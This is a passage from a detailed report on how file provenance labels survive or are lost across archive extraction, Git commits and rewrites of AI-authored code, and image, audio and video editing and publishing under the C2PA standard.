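Byeon used Procmon, a Microsoft tool that logs file operations, to find out which program had created the unmarked copy in 7-Zip's case. 7-Zip created the file, wrote its contents two milliseconds later and closed it after 15 milliseconds. Windows Explorer first accessed the file at 50 milliseconds. The log contained no attempt to write a mark before 7-Zip closed the file, so 7-Zip had never added one.

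Byeon also compared the chains of functions that led to each write. Both chains used the same low-level code to write the file, but one began with 7-Zip's extraction function and the other with its function for opening an item. Byeon concluded that the developers had probably repaired the extraction function and missed the older code for opening files. The traces fit that explanation but don't prove it, though a programmer could check it against 7-Zip's public source code. Byeon published no comparable traces for ALZip, so the explanation is more speculative there.

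Compared with the earlier tests of 7-Zip, the result is surprising:

| 7-Zip version | Tester | Archive | Extracted to a folder | Opened by double-click |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15.14 | Lawrence, in donnie B.'s discussion | Single | No mark | Mark kept |
| 24.09, default setting | Attackd | Single | No mark | Not reported |
| 24.09, setting not stated | Byeon | ZIP inside a ZIP | Mark kept | No mark |

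Attackd and Byeon tested the same version of 7-Zip, but extracted files lost the Mark of the Web in Attackd's test and kept it in Byeon's. The most likely reason is that 7-Zip's setting for copying the mark to extracted files was on in Byeon's test, although Byeon doesn't mention the setting and describes the Windows configuration as standard. If so, the files would have lost the mark in both tests under 7-Zip's default settings.

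A single test file is enough to show that version 24.09 doesn't always preserve the mark on files from nested archives, but it can't show how often the mark is lost. Byeon acknowledges that other archive formats, deeper nesting, different file types and other archive programs might behave differently.

The experiment also can't show whether nesting causes the loss, because Byeon changed only how the file was opened and didn't try double-clicking a file in an archive that wasn't nested. If that also produces an unmarked copy, the problem affects far more people than the paper's title suggests. Lawrence's 2016 result is evidence against this, but 7-Zip has changed a great deal since then.

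Byeon checked whether each copy had a mark but didn't report whether SmartScreen displayed a warning, and states that the paper doesn't prove a universal way around SmartScreen. The results also may not apply to users today, because the tested version was already more than a year old when the paper appeared in March 2026. The changelog entry for the September 2026 fix is too brief to show whether it closed this gap.

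### Should Windows write the mark?

A program can write the Zone.Identifier stream itself or leave this to a Windows service, IAttachmentExecute. The program gives the service the file's location and source, and Windows determines whether to add a mark and what to put in it.

Lawrence recommends the Windows service because it follows the organisation's policy without extra work by the programmer and keeps up with changes to the format. When Microsoft added web addresses to the mark in Windows 10, programs that used the service didn't need their own code for the new fields.

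The third reason is that Windows caches the zones of files it has recently checked. If a program checks a new file's zone before the file has a mark, Windows may cache the file as local. If another program then writes the mark directly to the stream, Windows can keep returning the old zone. The Windows service clears this cache when it saves a mark.

Byeon also favours the service, arguing that archive programs create files in many parts of their code, including those that handle the toolbar, the right-click menu and drag-and-drop. Programmers can easily miss one of these parts. Writing the stream can also fail even when the file itself saves correctly, leaving an unmarked file and no obvious error.

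The service makes marks more consistent, but it only works when a program calls it. If 7-Zip's developer forgot to add a mark when a user double-clicks a file, he could just as easily forget to call the service at that point. To ensure that every file gets a mark, he would need to send all newly created files through the same code, or test each way of creating one.

Mozilla considered using the Windows service in Firefox but rejected it because, according to Mozilla's documentation, the service "triggers operations that can hang the application". Firefox writes the stream directly instead. According to Kimura, the delay came from the malware scan, and Windows had no option to mark a file without scanning it. He thought the scan was unnecessary because antivirus software would check the file again when someone opened it. Another developer wanted to reconsider the decision at the time, but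 it still stands.

Mozilla also describes direct writing as compatible with all future versions of Windows. This claim and Lawrence's warning about changes to the format can both be true. Future versions may continue to accept the stream that Firefox writes today, but Firefox's developers would have to add any new fields themselves.

For a browser, Mozilla's choice is reasonable. Firefox respects the Windows policy setting, and its downloads were marked in Attackd's tests. The problem with remembered zones is also less likely to affect a new download, because it arises only if a program checks the file before Firefox has marked it. The case for the Windows service is stronger for archive programs, whose developers have repeatedly had to fix their own propagation code. But Byeon concedes that calling the service for thousands of small files could slow an archive program too, and suggests calling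 it only for programs, scripts and Office documents. Other files would then go unmarked, which might be acceptable for security but would lose the record of where they came from.

Microsoft has taken a different approach with disk images, which are single files that Windows can open as if they were drives. Lawrence explains that current versions of Windows 11 apply the image's mark to every file inside it, although those files have no Zone.Identifier streams. When a program requests a file's zone, Windows determines it from the image, so no program has to copy the mark while the file remains there. This method can't replace copying the mark to files extracted from a ZIP archive, because those files no longer have any connection to the archive.

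## Committing files and AI-written code to version control

Most programmers use the version control system Git to record changes to their projects and share them. Git stores very little about each file beyond its contents. Peter B. (2024), in *git support for "xattrs" (extended filesystem attributes)?*, asked Git's mailing list whether it could preserve extended attributes for an archival collection. Junio C Hamano, Git's maintainer, replied that Git tracks a file's contents, its path name and whether it is executable, and "Nothing else". Git doesn't record the file's owner or when it was last changed.

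### What happens to a file's labels

A commit is a saved snapshot of a project's files, with a message, the author's name and a link to the previous commit. When someone commits a downloaded report.pdf, Git copies the file's main contents into its database and leaves out anything stored beside them, such as a source address in an extended attribute or a Mark-of-the-Web. The original file keeps its label, as with iCloud Drive, so the loss appears only when a colleague clones the project (downloads a full copy).

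Labels inside a file normally survive. A photo with Exif fields and Content Credentials comes out of Git with the same bytes, so its hard binding still matches. The exception is a project that uses a filter, which changes files as they enter or leave Git's database. Git can also convert line endings between the Windows and Unix styles. This conversion usually skips photos and other binary files, but an SVG drawing is text, and changing its line endings would break a hard binding.

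Other developers on the mailing list suggested workarounds. Jeff King pointed to etckeeper and metastore, older tools that save the attributes in a separate file within the project and restore them later. brian m. carlson recommended listing the attributes in the mtree format and having Git run a script to restore them after each checkout. Peter B. tried an mtree program on a downloaded video, and the resulting text file included the video's source address, title and date. Git can store that file, but a clone doesn't install the restoring script, so each colleague has to set it up before the labels reappear.

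### Three places to label AI-written code

Git's blame command shows which commit last changed each line of a file and who made that commit. But coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands with little supervision, often commit under the developer's name, so blame shows a human author for lines the agent wrote.

Reading the code is a poor substitute for a label. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-generated code. When the researchers told them that an AI had generated the code, they checked it more and repaired it better. The study used short fragments, so the benefit may differ in a large project.

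The simplest label is a trailer, a line in a fixed format at the end of the commit message. Anthropic's agent Claude Code adds one that begins "Co-Authored-By: Claude" and identifies the model, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). The Linux kernel's guidelines call for a different trailer, Assisted-by, which gives the tool and model. Under those guidelines, only humans may add the Signed-off-by trailer, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. A trailer describes the whole commit, so it doesn't show which lines the AI wrote.

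A Git note can hold more detail, such as a list of individual files and line numbers. *Tracybot* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing code back to the prompts that produced it, defines a note as a short text attached to a commit but stored separately. Developers can therefore add a note without changing the commit.

The third option is a trace file or database entry, which can also list individual lines. A team might keep these records in the project, on a developer's computer or on a company server.

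### Why notes get left behind

Git identifies each commit by a hash, a long number that it computes from the commit's files, message, author and dates, and from the previous commit's hash. Changing any of these creates a new commit with a new hash.

Several everyday operations create new commits from old ones. A rebase replays a series of commits on top of a newer version of the project. A cherry-pick copies one commit to another branch (a separate line of development). A squash merge combines all the changes on a branch into one new commit. The new commits usually have different hashes, even when the code stays the same.

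Git files each note under the hash of the commit it describes. After a rebase, the note is still filed under the old hash, because Git doesn't copy it to the new one by default. The old note may remain on the developer's computer for a long time, but someone who runs blame on the rebased code gets the new hash and finds no note under it.

The table shows what Git keeps without special settings or extensions. It applies when the trace file is part of the project and identifies commits by their hashes.

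| Operation | Trailer | Git note | Trace file in the project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebase | Kept | Left on the old commit | File kept, but the hashes in it are out of date |
| Squash merge | Kept only if the new message includes it | Left on the old commits | File kept, but hashes and perhaps line numbers are out of date |
| Cherry-pick | Kept | Left on the original commit | Copied only if the chosen commit changed it, with the old hash |
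| Push (upload to a server) | Kept | Not sent | Sent with the commit |
| Clone | Kept | Not downloaded | Downloaded with the project |

Trailers usually survive because Git copies the commit message in most of these operations. Data stored elsewhere in the commit can be lost. Jujutsu, a newer version control program that works with Git projects, gives each change an ID that stays the same when the commit is rewritten. It can store this ID in the commit's header, a set of fields separate from the message. In *git rebase / history rewrite*, a reader comment on the Linux news site LWN, kleptog (2026) points out that standard Git strips this field during a rebase or cherry-pick. The field also disappears when developers send their changes by email.

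An ordinary merge avoids these problems because it keeps the branch's original commits and adds one that joins them to the main branch. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) examined 2,794 merged pull requests (proposed changes that maintainers review before accepting) that contained AI-written code. Of these, 2,575 (92%) were squash or rebase merges, and 219 were ordinary merges. A label that survives only an ordinary merge would usually be lost from code like this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that such a label "creates a confident but incomplete history", since the labels that remain look like the full record.

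A trailer survives a squash merge only if the person merging, or the website they use, includes it in the new commit message. *Agentic Delegation* offers some evidence that trailers often survive. It collected 7.8 million commits with Claude's trailer and discarded 1.6 million that had no linked author account, which were mostly from bots or by-products of squash merges. Those squashed commits had lost the link to their author but still had the trailer. The dataset can't show how many other squash merges dropped the trailer, because it includes only commits that have one.

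Some coding agents leave their main label outside the commit, for example in the branch name. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub in October 2025 for their paper *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*. They found about 2.1 million matches for branch names beginning with "codex/", which OpenAI's agent Codex uses, but only about 305 commits with Codex's email address as author or co-author. For Claude Code, they found about 2.7 million commits and 20,700 branches. GitHub's record of a pull request can preserve the branch name, but after a squash merge the project's main history may show no sign of Codex. Someone who clones the project and reads that history would then see far more work labelled as Claude's than as Codex's, regardless of how much each agent wrote.

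### Agent Trace: a common format

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published *Agent Trace* in January 2026 as a draft format for recording where code came from. Each record lists the files in a change and the range of lines that came from each AI conversation. It can also label a range as human, AI, mixed or unknown, name the model, and link to the conversation.

The line numbers in a record apply only to the version of the file it describes. To find out who wrote the current line 50, a program runs `git blame` to find the commit that last changed the line. It then looks up the record for that commit and checks which range contains the line's number in that version. If a rebase has given the commit a new hash, the program can't find the record for it.

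The draft doesn't say how to prevent this. It leaves each tool's developers to decide where to store records and how to handle rebases and merges, and says that experience with different tools may influence later versions. Two methods partly solve the problem. A project that uses Jujutsu can identify a commit by its change ID, which, as Cursor notes, stays stable across rebases. A record can also include a hash of the lines in a range, so that a program can recognise them after they move. The hash matches only if the text is unchanged, so renaming one variable would break the match.

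If a tool stores its trace file in the project, the file can't contain the hash of the commit it belongs to, because a Git commit's hash depends on every file in the commit. The tool has to add the trace file in a later commit or keep it somewhere else.

The draft also doesn't require a record to identify a commit. Its example of a minimal valid record shows only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, which means little once anyone has edited that file. The example also breaks the draft's own rules, because its version number is 0.1.0 and the rules require a two-part number such as 1.0. These faults are ordinary in an early draft, but two tools could both follow Agent Trace and still be unable to find each other's records.

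The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) put Agent Trace in the "Assess" category of its April technology review and reported early support from Git AI and the coding agents Cline and OpenCode.

### Git AI: rebuilding the labels after each change

Git AI is an open-source extension that stores line-by-line records of AI authorship in Git notes and tries to update them whenever Git rewrites a commit. It depends on agents to report their own edits. According to its version 1.0 announcement, Git AI takes a snapshot just before an agent edits a file and attributes any changes since the previous snapshot to a human. It takes another just after the edit and attributes the new changes to the agent. When the developer commits, Git AI combines the snapshots into a note listing which lines came from which AI conversation.

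After a rebase, Git AI takes the attributions from the old version of the branch and goes through the new commits in order. For each one, it works out which added lines match lines an agent wrote earlier, and writes a new note. For a squash merge, it combines the attributions from all the old commits before the developer makes the new one. For a cherry-pick, it uses blame to find the AI-written lines in the chosen commit. According to its current documentation, Git AI also pushes and fetches the notes along with the code, which Git doesn't do by default. The documentation lists gaps for git mv, which renames files, and for filter-branch and git replace, which can alter a project's history.

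Git AI has to recalculate the lines rather than copy the old note, as the following example shows. Suppose an agent creates a 30-line file and commits it with a trailer and a note recording that it wrote lines 1 to 30. A developer then inserts 10 lines after line 12 and commits that change separately. The file now has 40 lines. The agent wrote lines 1 to 12 and 23 to 40, and the developer wrote lines 13 to 22. A squash merge then turns the two commits into one.

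| Label after the squash merge | Lines marked as AI | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trailer kept, and a reader counts the whole commit as AI | 40 | Includes the developer's 10 lines |
| Trailer dropped | 0 | Misses all 30 of the agent's lines |
| Note left on the old commit | 0 | Misses all 30 of the agent's lines |
| Old note copied without changes | 30 | Marks 10 of the developer's lines as AI and misses 10 of the agent's |
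| Note recalculated by Git AI, working as designed | 30 | Correct |

The copied note gives the right total but is wrong about half of the file. An Agent Trace record would also fail, because it would refer to the old commit. A hash of the agent's original 30 lines wouldn't help, since the developer's insertion split them into two blocks. If the developer had added the 10 lines at the end of the file instead, both the copied note and the hash would have worked.

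### Where Git AI still lost labels

Git AI's version 1.0 announcement promised that developers could merge, rebase, cherry-pick, squash and reset "without losing your AI attributions". Git AI's changelogs from May and June 2026 show that this wasn't always true. Its *Improved Attribution and Harness Engineering* reports that several teams had lost notes or had them attached to the wrong code, in cases involving squash merges, rebased branches and pull requests from forks (separate copies of a project that outside contributors often work in). Updating a pull request partway through a review could also break its notes.

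A misplaced note can do more harm than a missing one because it leads a reviewer to think that a person wrote an agent's code, or the reverse. The developers fixed these cases and added tests to catch the same errors in future.

Git AI's *Sessions v2 and Cursor background agents* describes another loss, where combining commits during a rebase dropped the information about human authors. It also reports that Git AI had missed some edits at an earlier stage because it used the same code to handle GitHub Copilot's edit reports from the command line and from code editors, which come in different forms. Git AI had also needed to support more of the ways Codex edits files. If Git AI never receives a report of an edit, rebuilding the notes later can't recover the label.

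Git AI is the only approach in the table above that preserves line-level labels through a squash merge, and its developers found these bugs because large teams used the tool. The bugs don't make the design a bad one, but new gaps are likely because Git AI has to reproduce the effect of nearly every Git command that can rewrite history and keep up with changes to each agent.

Git AI is also now part of OpenAI, according to a banner on its home page, *Track AI Code all the way to production*. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), a digest of technology news, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had hired Git AI's founders to help measure the value of Codex's work. OpenAI now has a tool that can compare its own agent with its competitors' agents, so users have reason to check how the tool counts each agent's work. Checking is easier than with a closed product because the extension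 is open source and anyone with access to a project's notes can read them.

### How much AI-written code has a label

Researchers can't count missing labels directly, so they look for other signs of AI use. Many projects contain instruction or configuration files for coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md. If a project has these files but no commit with an AI label, either nobody used the agent there or its work went unlabelled.

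Robbes and colleagues used this method in *Agentic Much?* (2026) and again in a follow-up on newer projects, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026). *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) provides a similar count from a separate sample.

| Sample | Projects with signs of agent files | Share with no AI-labelled commit |
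| --- | --- | --- |
| *Agentic Much?* | 15,467 | 39% |
| Older projects, recounted in April 2026 | 18,768 | 35% |
| Newer projects, created after August 2025 | 7,680 | 27% |
| *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* | 4,738 | 28% |

The share without labels is lower in the newer projects, but these figures overstate how common labelling is. A single labelled commit moves a project out of the last column, even if thousands of its other AI-written commits have no label.

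The follow-up also found that the median commit without an AI label added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in newer ones. Robbes and colleagues consider it implausible that people suddenly began writing so much more code, and suggest that many of these commits came from agents, though they say this still needs testing. The age of the projects could also explain the increase, since a new project needs whole files where an old one may need small repairs. But the median for labelled AI commits rose much less, from 30 lines to 42, so project age probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

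Commit counts from scientific software also suggest that labels are rare. In *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) searched commits from January to September 2026 for AI attribution lines. In the median quantum computing project, 0.57% of commits had one, compared with 1.54% in the median project among other scientific Python libraries. Yet 78% of the people who answered a survey question on the subject (715 of 917) said they used AI for quantum tasks. The figures aren't directly comparable, because respondents may not contribute to those projects and may use AI for work other than writing code. Still, AI probably helped with more of the commits than were labelled.

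In some of the projects Li and colleagues studied, a single contributor made most of the labelled commits, as many as 97% in one project. A project's disclosure rate can therefore depend heavily on one person's habits or settings.

Whether a commit credits AI also depends on the tool. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) analysed 14,300 commits, nearly all of which mentioned AI. Of those that mentioned Claude, 80.5% explicitly credited it with a contribution, compared with 9.0% of those that mentioned Copilot. Claude Code adds its trailer automatically, which probably explains much of the difference. A comparison of labelled commits may therefore reflect the tools' default settings more than how much code each tool wrote.

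*Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) found no AI co-author trailers in 23,065 commits from three years of a university course on designing prototypes. Some students disclosed their use of AI, but only in prose, such as in a project's README file, so a program that searches for trailers would have counted all of their work as human.

### What self-declared labels miss

All of these labels depend on an agent or a person choosing to declare the AI's work. Researchers can't detect every commit made with Claude's help from Claude Code's trailer, although *Agentic Delegation* states that they can. Robbes and colleagues note that a setting turns the trailer off, and they found projects whose instruction files include a rule that agents must never sign commits. Some agents leave commits to the developer. Code that someone copies from a chatbot or accepts from an editor's autocomplete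 usually has no trailer either.

Unlabelled AI code can also end up labelled as human-written. *AgenTag* (2026) examined a research dataset that classified pull requests by the account that submitted them. At least 5% of the pull requests classified as human contained explicit statements that an AI had written them, so the true share was probably higher. Git AI's method carries the same risk. It attributes changes between agent edits to a human, so code from a chatbot or an unsupported agent would be recorded as human work. Agent Trace's "unknown" type would be more accurate for such code, but a tool can use it only after detecting that the source is unknown.

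Labels can also give an AI too much credit. A developer might rewrite most of an agent's code before committing it, and the trailer would stay the same. With line-by-line records, someone has to decide how much editing makes an AI's line count as a person's. *Tracybot* compares the old and new versions of each changed block using BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. If the score is above 0.75, the block keeps its AI label, so that reformatting or renaming doesn't relabel the agent's code as the developer's. The threshold is adjustable, so two teams with different settings could report different amounts of AI-written code for the same project.

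A trailer is plain text, so anyone can type Claude's name into a commit message or delete it before committing. Developers can sign their commits cryptographically, but as with Content Credentials, a signature doesn't prove that the trailer is true.

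## Editing and re-encoding images, audio and video

Git returns a committed photo byte for byte, so any Content Credentials inside it survive. Editing a photo changes the picture and invalidates its existing credentials, so the edited version has valid credentials only if the editing program can sign new ones.

### How a manifest is built

In its technical specification, C2PA (2026) gives the example of a camera that signs each photo as it takes it. The camera builds the manifest in four steps:

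1. It writes assertions, which are separate, labelled statements about the photo. One might give the camera's model and location, and another might hold a thumbnail.
2. It computes the hard binding, a hash of the photo file's bytes, and stores this as a further assertion.
3. It writes a claim, which lists the assertions and gives a hash of each.
4. It signs the claim with a private key and embeds the assertions, claim and signature in the JPEG file.

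The signature protects the assertions through this chain of hashes. If someone changes the camera model, that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they then update the hash, the claim no longer matches the signature. If they change a pixel, the image no longer matches the hard binding, and a replacement hard binding would not match its hash in the claim.

The hard binding can't cover the whole file, because the hash is stored in the manifest, which is part of the file, and a hash of every byte would have to include itself. The camera therefore skips the manifest's bytes and records which ones it skipped. Suppose a photo has 5,000,000 bytes and the manifest takes up bytes 2,000 to 51,999. The camera hashes everything before and after that range. A checking program reads the range from the manifest, hashes the bytes outside it and compares the result with the stored hash.

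For JPEG, PNG and GIF files, C2PA prefers a method that hashes the file's named blocks instead of numbered byte ranges. MP4 video has its own method. With any of these methods, a program can also exclude other parts of the file, such as the Exif fields, from the hash.

### Resizing in a program that doesn't know the standard

Suppose a picture editor at a website shrinks a signed photo from 6,000 × 4,000 pixels to 1,200 × 800, using a program that doesn't support C2PA. The program decodes the JPEG into a grid of 24 million pixels, reduces it to 960,000 and compresses the result as a new JPEG. The bytes of the new image data are almost entirely different from the old ones. The program then either leaves out the manifest or copies it with the old hash, which no longer matches.

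If an editing program copies the manifest into the new file, a checking program finds a genuine signature but a hash that doesn't match the file. The manifest still shows what the camera recorded about the original, but the checking program can't tell whether someone only shrank the picture or also added a person to it. C2PA calls a scaled or re-encoded copy a "rendition" and a change of meaning an "editorial transformation", but the hash check, which C2PA calls a "hard binding", fails in both cases. Even saving the photo again at the same size normally breaks it.

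Most software drops the manifest because the usual image-decoding code returns only the pixels, and keeping anything else takes extra work. In PNG files, the manifest's chunk name also marks it as unsafe to copy after the image has been changed.

Many publishers also deliberately removed metadata to make their pages load faster. In Sourcefabric's *Why photo metadata matters*, the managing director of IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, recalls a "big move" to strip websites down to as few bytes as possible. C2PA manifests are an obvious target because they can contain thumbnails and the manifests of earlier versions, which add to their size. C2PA allows manifests to be compressed for cases where the manifest is large and the file is small.

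Speed may not explain much of the stripping, though. *Who kills our metadata* (Melcher System, 2018) reports that the IT directors of several press sites agreed there was hardly any technical reason to strip metadata. Some blamed ignorance or negligence, while the New York Times said it was protecting its journalists.

If a program that can't sign copied the manifest, it would preserve more information than if it dropped it, but every legitimate resize would look like possible tampering, and readers would soon learn to ignore the warning. Because both options have drawbacks, C2PA relies on editing programs to sign the changes they make.

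### How a supporting program keeps the history

A program that supports C2PA checks the old manifest before doing the same resize. After resizing the photo, it writes a new manifest with a hard binding to the new file. The new manifest lists what the program did, such as opening and resizing the photo, and lists the original as an ingredient, C2PA's term for existing content used to make something new. The ingredient assertion refers to the old manifest, and the program stores both manifests in the new file.

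A program that checks the edited file compares it only with the newest manifest, which C2PA calls the active manifest. The old manifest's hard binding can't match the new pixels, but its signature still protects its statements about the original. If a designer combines two signed photos, both become ingredients of the new image, so the history can branch.

A later reader of this history has to trust that the editing program compared the original pixels with the old hard binding and recorded the result honestly. The new file usually doesn't contain those pixels, so nobody can repeat the comparison. C2PA has required programs to validate their ingredients since version 2.1 of its specification, from September 2024.

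In September 2025, a software developer published a photo of a shopping mall storefront on his blog. A friend had taken it with a Leica M11-P, which signed it, and the developer had then edited it in Adobe Lightroom, which signed the result. Leica's manifest included 29 Exif values. Lightroom's manifest recorded a rotated crop, an exposure setting of 60 and a sharpness setting of 52. Adobe's online inspector showed only vague descriptions of these edits, although the exact values were in the file.

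The developer had struggled to find any photo with a complete signed history. He also couldn't edit signed photos from Google's Pixel 10 phone in Lightroom or Photoshop, because the phone and Adobe's programs used mismatched versions of the standard. Adobe was working on a fix. Two products that support Content Credentials can therefore still fail to pass them on.

Support has grown since then. IPTC (2026) lists Photoshop, Lightroom and the video editor Premiere among the programs that can preserve a file's history. Camera Bits says in *See Content Authenticity Standards in a Live Demo* (2026) that its photo software, Photo Mechanic, can keep a picture's full provenance even when the user's working folder contains only edited versions.

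InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes Apple's separate approach, an iPhone 18 Pro camera mode that signs the data at the sensor. Apple's servers then develop the photo under Apple's own signature. An editing program that can read C2PA manifests may not be able to preserve that signature.

### Audio and video

Re-encoding is even more common for video than for photos. A streaming service typically makes several copies of a video at different resolutions so people with slow connections can watch it. Each copy has different bytes, so it needs its own hard binding. For MP4 video split into fragments, C2PA adds hashing information for each fragment, so a player can check one without the rest.

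France Télévisions signs its daily news programme as a single MP4 file, according to IPTC. C2PA has published rules for live streams, but as of July 2026, IPTC knew of no service using them in regular production.

Converting a file to another format can also remove the manifest, because the new format may have no place for it. C2PA added support for the audio format Ogg Vorbis only in version 2.3, so programs exporting to it earlier had no standard way to embed a manifest. Broadcasting in Japan has a similar problem. 小寺 (2026) reports in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義* that stations there can't include Content Credentials in the broadcast signal. Even if a station signed its recording correctly, viewers would receive an unsigned version over the air.

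### Where publishing loses the manifest

The storefront photo kept its credentials through the camera and the editing program, but the blog page displayed a smaller version without them. Clicking on it opened a larger version that still had them. A program had probably resized the photo for the page without signing the result. Anyone who saved the picture as it appeared on the page would have got a copy with no record of its history.

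On large websites, the content management system, which is the software publishers use to run the site, often makes a thumbnail, a phone version and a desktop version of each photo automatically. IPTC advises publishers to sign all of them. If a newsroom signs the photo first and the system resizes it afterwards, only the original keeps a valid manifest. The system therefore has to sign each version itself or pass it to a program that can.

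Some of these systems are starting to support the standard. blooloop's *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026) reports that Fotoware added support in September to its software for storing and managing an organisation's media. Drupal, a widely used content management system, has a Content Credentials module in early testing. TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (2026) reports that the second test release fixed several faults in how the module checks files, but that important limitations remain.

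Photos can also lose their manifests at a content delivery network (CDN), a company that keeps copies of a site's images on servers close to its readers. Many CDNs shrink or convert the images, which can remove the manifest, and a publisher's staff won't notice if they check only their own copy. According to IPTC, publishers can set most CDNs to keep metadata. In *Cloudflare becomes the first major content delivery network to implement Content Credentials*, the Content Authenticity Initiative announced support for the standard in Cloudflare's image service. Adobe founded the Initiative, which promotes the standard.

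IPTC's *CDN analysis* shows how often news images from different networks have any IPTC metadata, such as a caption or credit. It doesn't cover Content Credentials, but software that strips one kind of embedded label may well strip the other.

| Delivery network | Images checked | Share with any IPTC metadata |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare | 2,545 | 7.4% |
| None identified | 1,772 | 12.8% |
| Akamai | 1,222 | 11.9% |
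| CloudFront | 1,013 | 12.5% |
| Fastly | 749 | 4.8% |
| Bunny | 32 | 0.0% |

About 87% of images with no identified delivery network had no IPTC metadata, a slightly smaller share than among the rest. Delivery networks therefore probably aren't the main reason that news photos lack it. The differences between networks may also reflect their customers' habits, since some publishers never embed metadata.

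A screenshot loses the manifest because the screenshot program saves the pixels on the screen and never opens the photo's file, so it has no manifest to copy or list as an ingredient. Photographing the screen also loses the original manifest, but a signing camera would give the new photo a valid manifest of its own. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) includes a check that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject rather than a flat screen.

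Publishers may also remove a file's provenance history deliberately. C2PA lets a program redact individual assertions, such as a location, but many tools don't yet support this well. IPTC therefore recommends that news publishers remove every existing manifest just before publication and add a new one with only the facts they are willing to vouch for. This protects sources and staff, but although the new manifest is valid, readers can't use it to trace the photo back to the camera.

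After a publisher releases a photo, other websites and social media platforms can strip its metadata. IPTC calls the metadata "removable by design" and recommends adding a soft binding where publishers can't prevent the loss.

### How many news photos have a manifest

IPTC's Metawatch project measures how much metadata remains in published news photos. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had a manifest in the July 2026 results.

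According to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026), the project collects images once a month. A program takes up to 20 recent articles from each publisher on a fixed list of news publishers around the world. It downloads each article's lead image, ignoring thumbnails and pictures further down the page. This should favour images with metadata, because lead images are the most likely to come from a photo agency with their credits intact.

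Of the 15 manifests, 13 were valid. One had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its image, which IPTC says typically happens when a CDN re-encodes the image. Software that copies a manifest onto changed pixels therefore seems rare, at least on news sites.

OpenAI had signed six of the 15 images, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two. None of the signers was a camera maker, although an Adobe manifest could include a camera's manifest as an ingredient. IPTC's four images came from its own website, and the other 11 came from seven news sites. In this small sample, pictures with Content Credentials came more often from an AI company than straight from a camera.

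The count can't show how many images lost a manifest. IPTC acknowledges that a single download from the end of the process is hardly enough to tell whether a photo's metadata was stripped or never existed. Few cameras sign photos, so many of the 6,830 images without a manifest probably never had one. Some publishers also send different pages to automated visitors than to human readers.

Photo agencies have embedded ordinary metadata in images for decades, so it gives a rough idea of how much stripping contributes to missing labels. IPTC's *Per-field breakdown* found a creator's name in only 7.1% of the images in the July run. Signed manifests would probably be little more common on the same websites, even if every camera produced them.

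The share of a publisher's images that carry credit information can change quickly. IPTC compared its 2026 results with a 2019 survey by the watermarking company IMATAG and found that the share rose from 0% to 95% at USA Today and fell from 31% to 0% at the Washington Post. The surveys sampled images differently, and IPTC's method tends to give higher figures. The Washington Post's share fell despite this, and USA Today's improvement is real because IMATAG's sample would have included its lead images.

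Manifests have become more common since July but are still rare. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports them in 0.54% of 7,350 images in November, or about 40, although C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of the standard. Some manifests also fail validation. In the November run, IPTC found manifests in four of the five images from its own website, and all four failed. IPTC lists them in a catch-all category for miscellaneous errors, which contained no images in July.

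### What the hash leaves uncovered

A manifest can also pass validation after someone has changed part of the file. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues critique the C2PA specifications in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (April 2026). They argue that C2PA offers only "weak file integrity", because a checking program can detect changes to the bytes that the hash covers but not to those it excludes. They want any change to the file to be detectable.

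The paper's main example is a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which leaves the GPS location out of the hard binding. After the location was changed, Proofmode Verify, a checking program that C2PA's conformance programme has approved, didn't detect the change and displayed the false location.

C2PA allows some metadata to be left out of the hash for privacy, so that people can remove a location later without invalidating the manifest. Leaving out the caption field also lets a newsroom editor correct a caption without signing the photo again, but it lets anyone else change the caption too. Golaszewski and colleagues propose handling later removals with additional signatures, which would protect the field but need support from more software.

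C2PA's specification partly addresses this by advising programs to include ordinary metadata in the hard binding "where possible" and to copy any values the signer wants to vouch for into a signed assertion. Under the specification, a signer isn't responsible for a GPS location that appears only in the Exif fields, even if the hash covers it, so nobody had vouched for the location in the altered Pixel photo.

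A reader who sees a location displayed beside a valid signature has no reason to think that the signature doesn't cover it. The most direct fix would be for programs that check signatures to hide unprotected fields or mark them clearly. C2PA could require this and still allow the exclusions that photographers need for privacy.

IPTC's July answers defend the standard more broadly. IPTC says that C2PA has addressed the problems identified in early versions, for example by requiring secure timestamps, and that government agencies have reviewed the underlying technology. IPTC doesn't discuss the excluded range. Critics also complain that nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so someone can replace it without detection. Requiring a timestamp doesn't solve that unless the signature also covers it.

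The full study by Golaszewski and colleagues found that approved checking programs sometimes disagreed about the same file and accepted signatures made with certificates known to be compromised. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. The critics attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, so a photo can lose its valid label even if it is never transferred.

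### What recent versions of the standard change

Golaszewski and colleagues based their full study on version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, from May 2025. They say version 2.3, which C2PA published around the end of that year, adopted some of their suggestions. They also say version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

Several changes in version 2.3 affect editing and re-encoding:

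- Programs can record proportional resizing as a separate action, so a reader can distinguish it from other edits.
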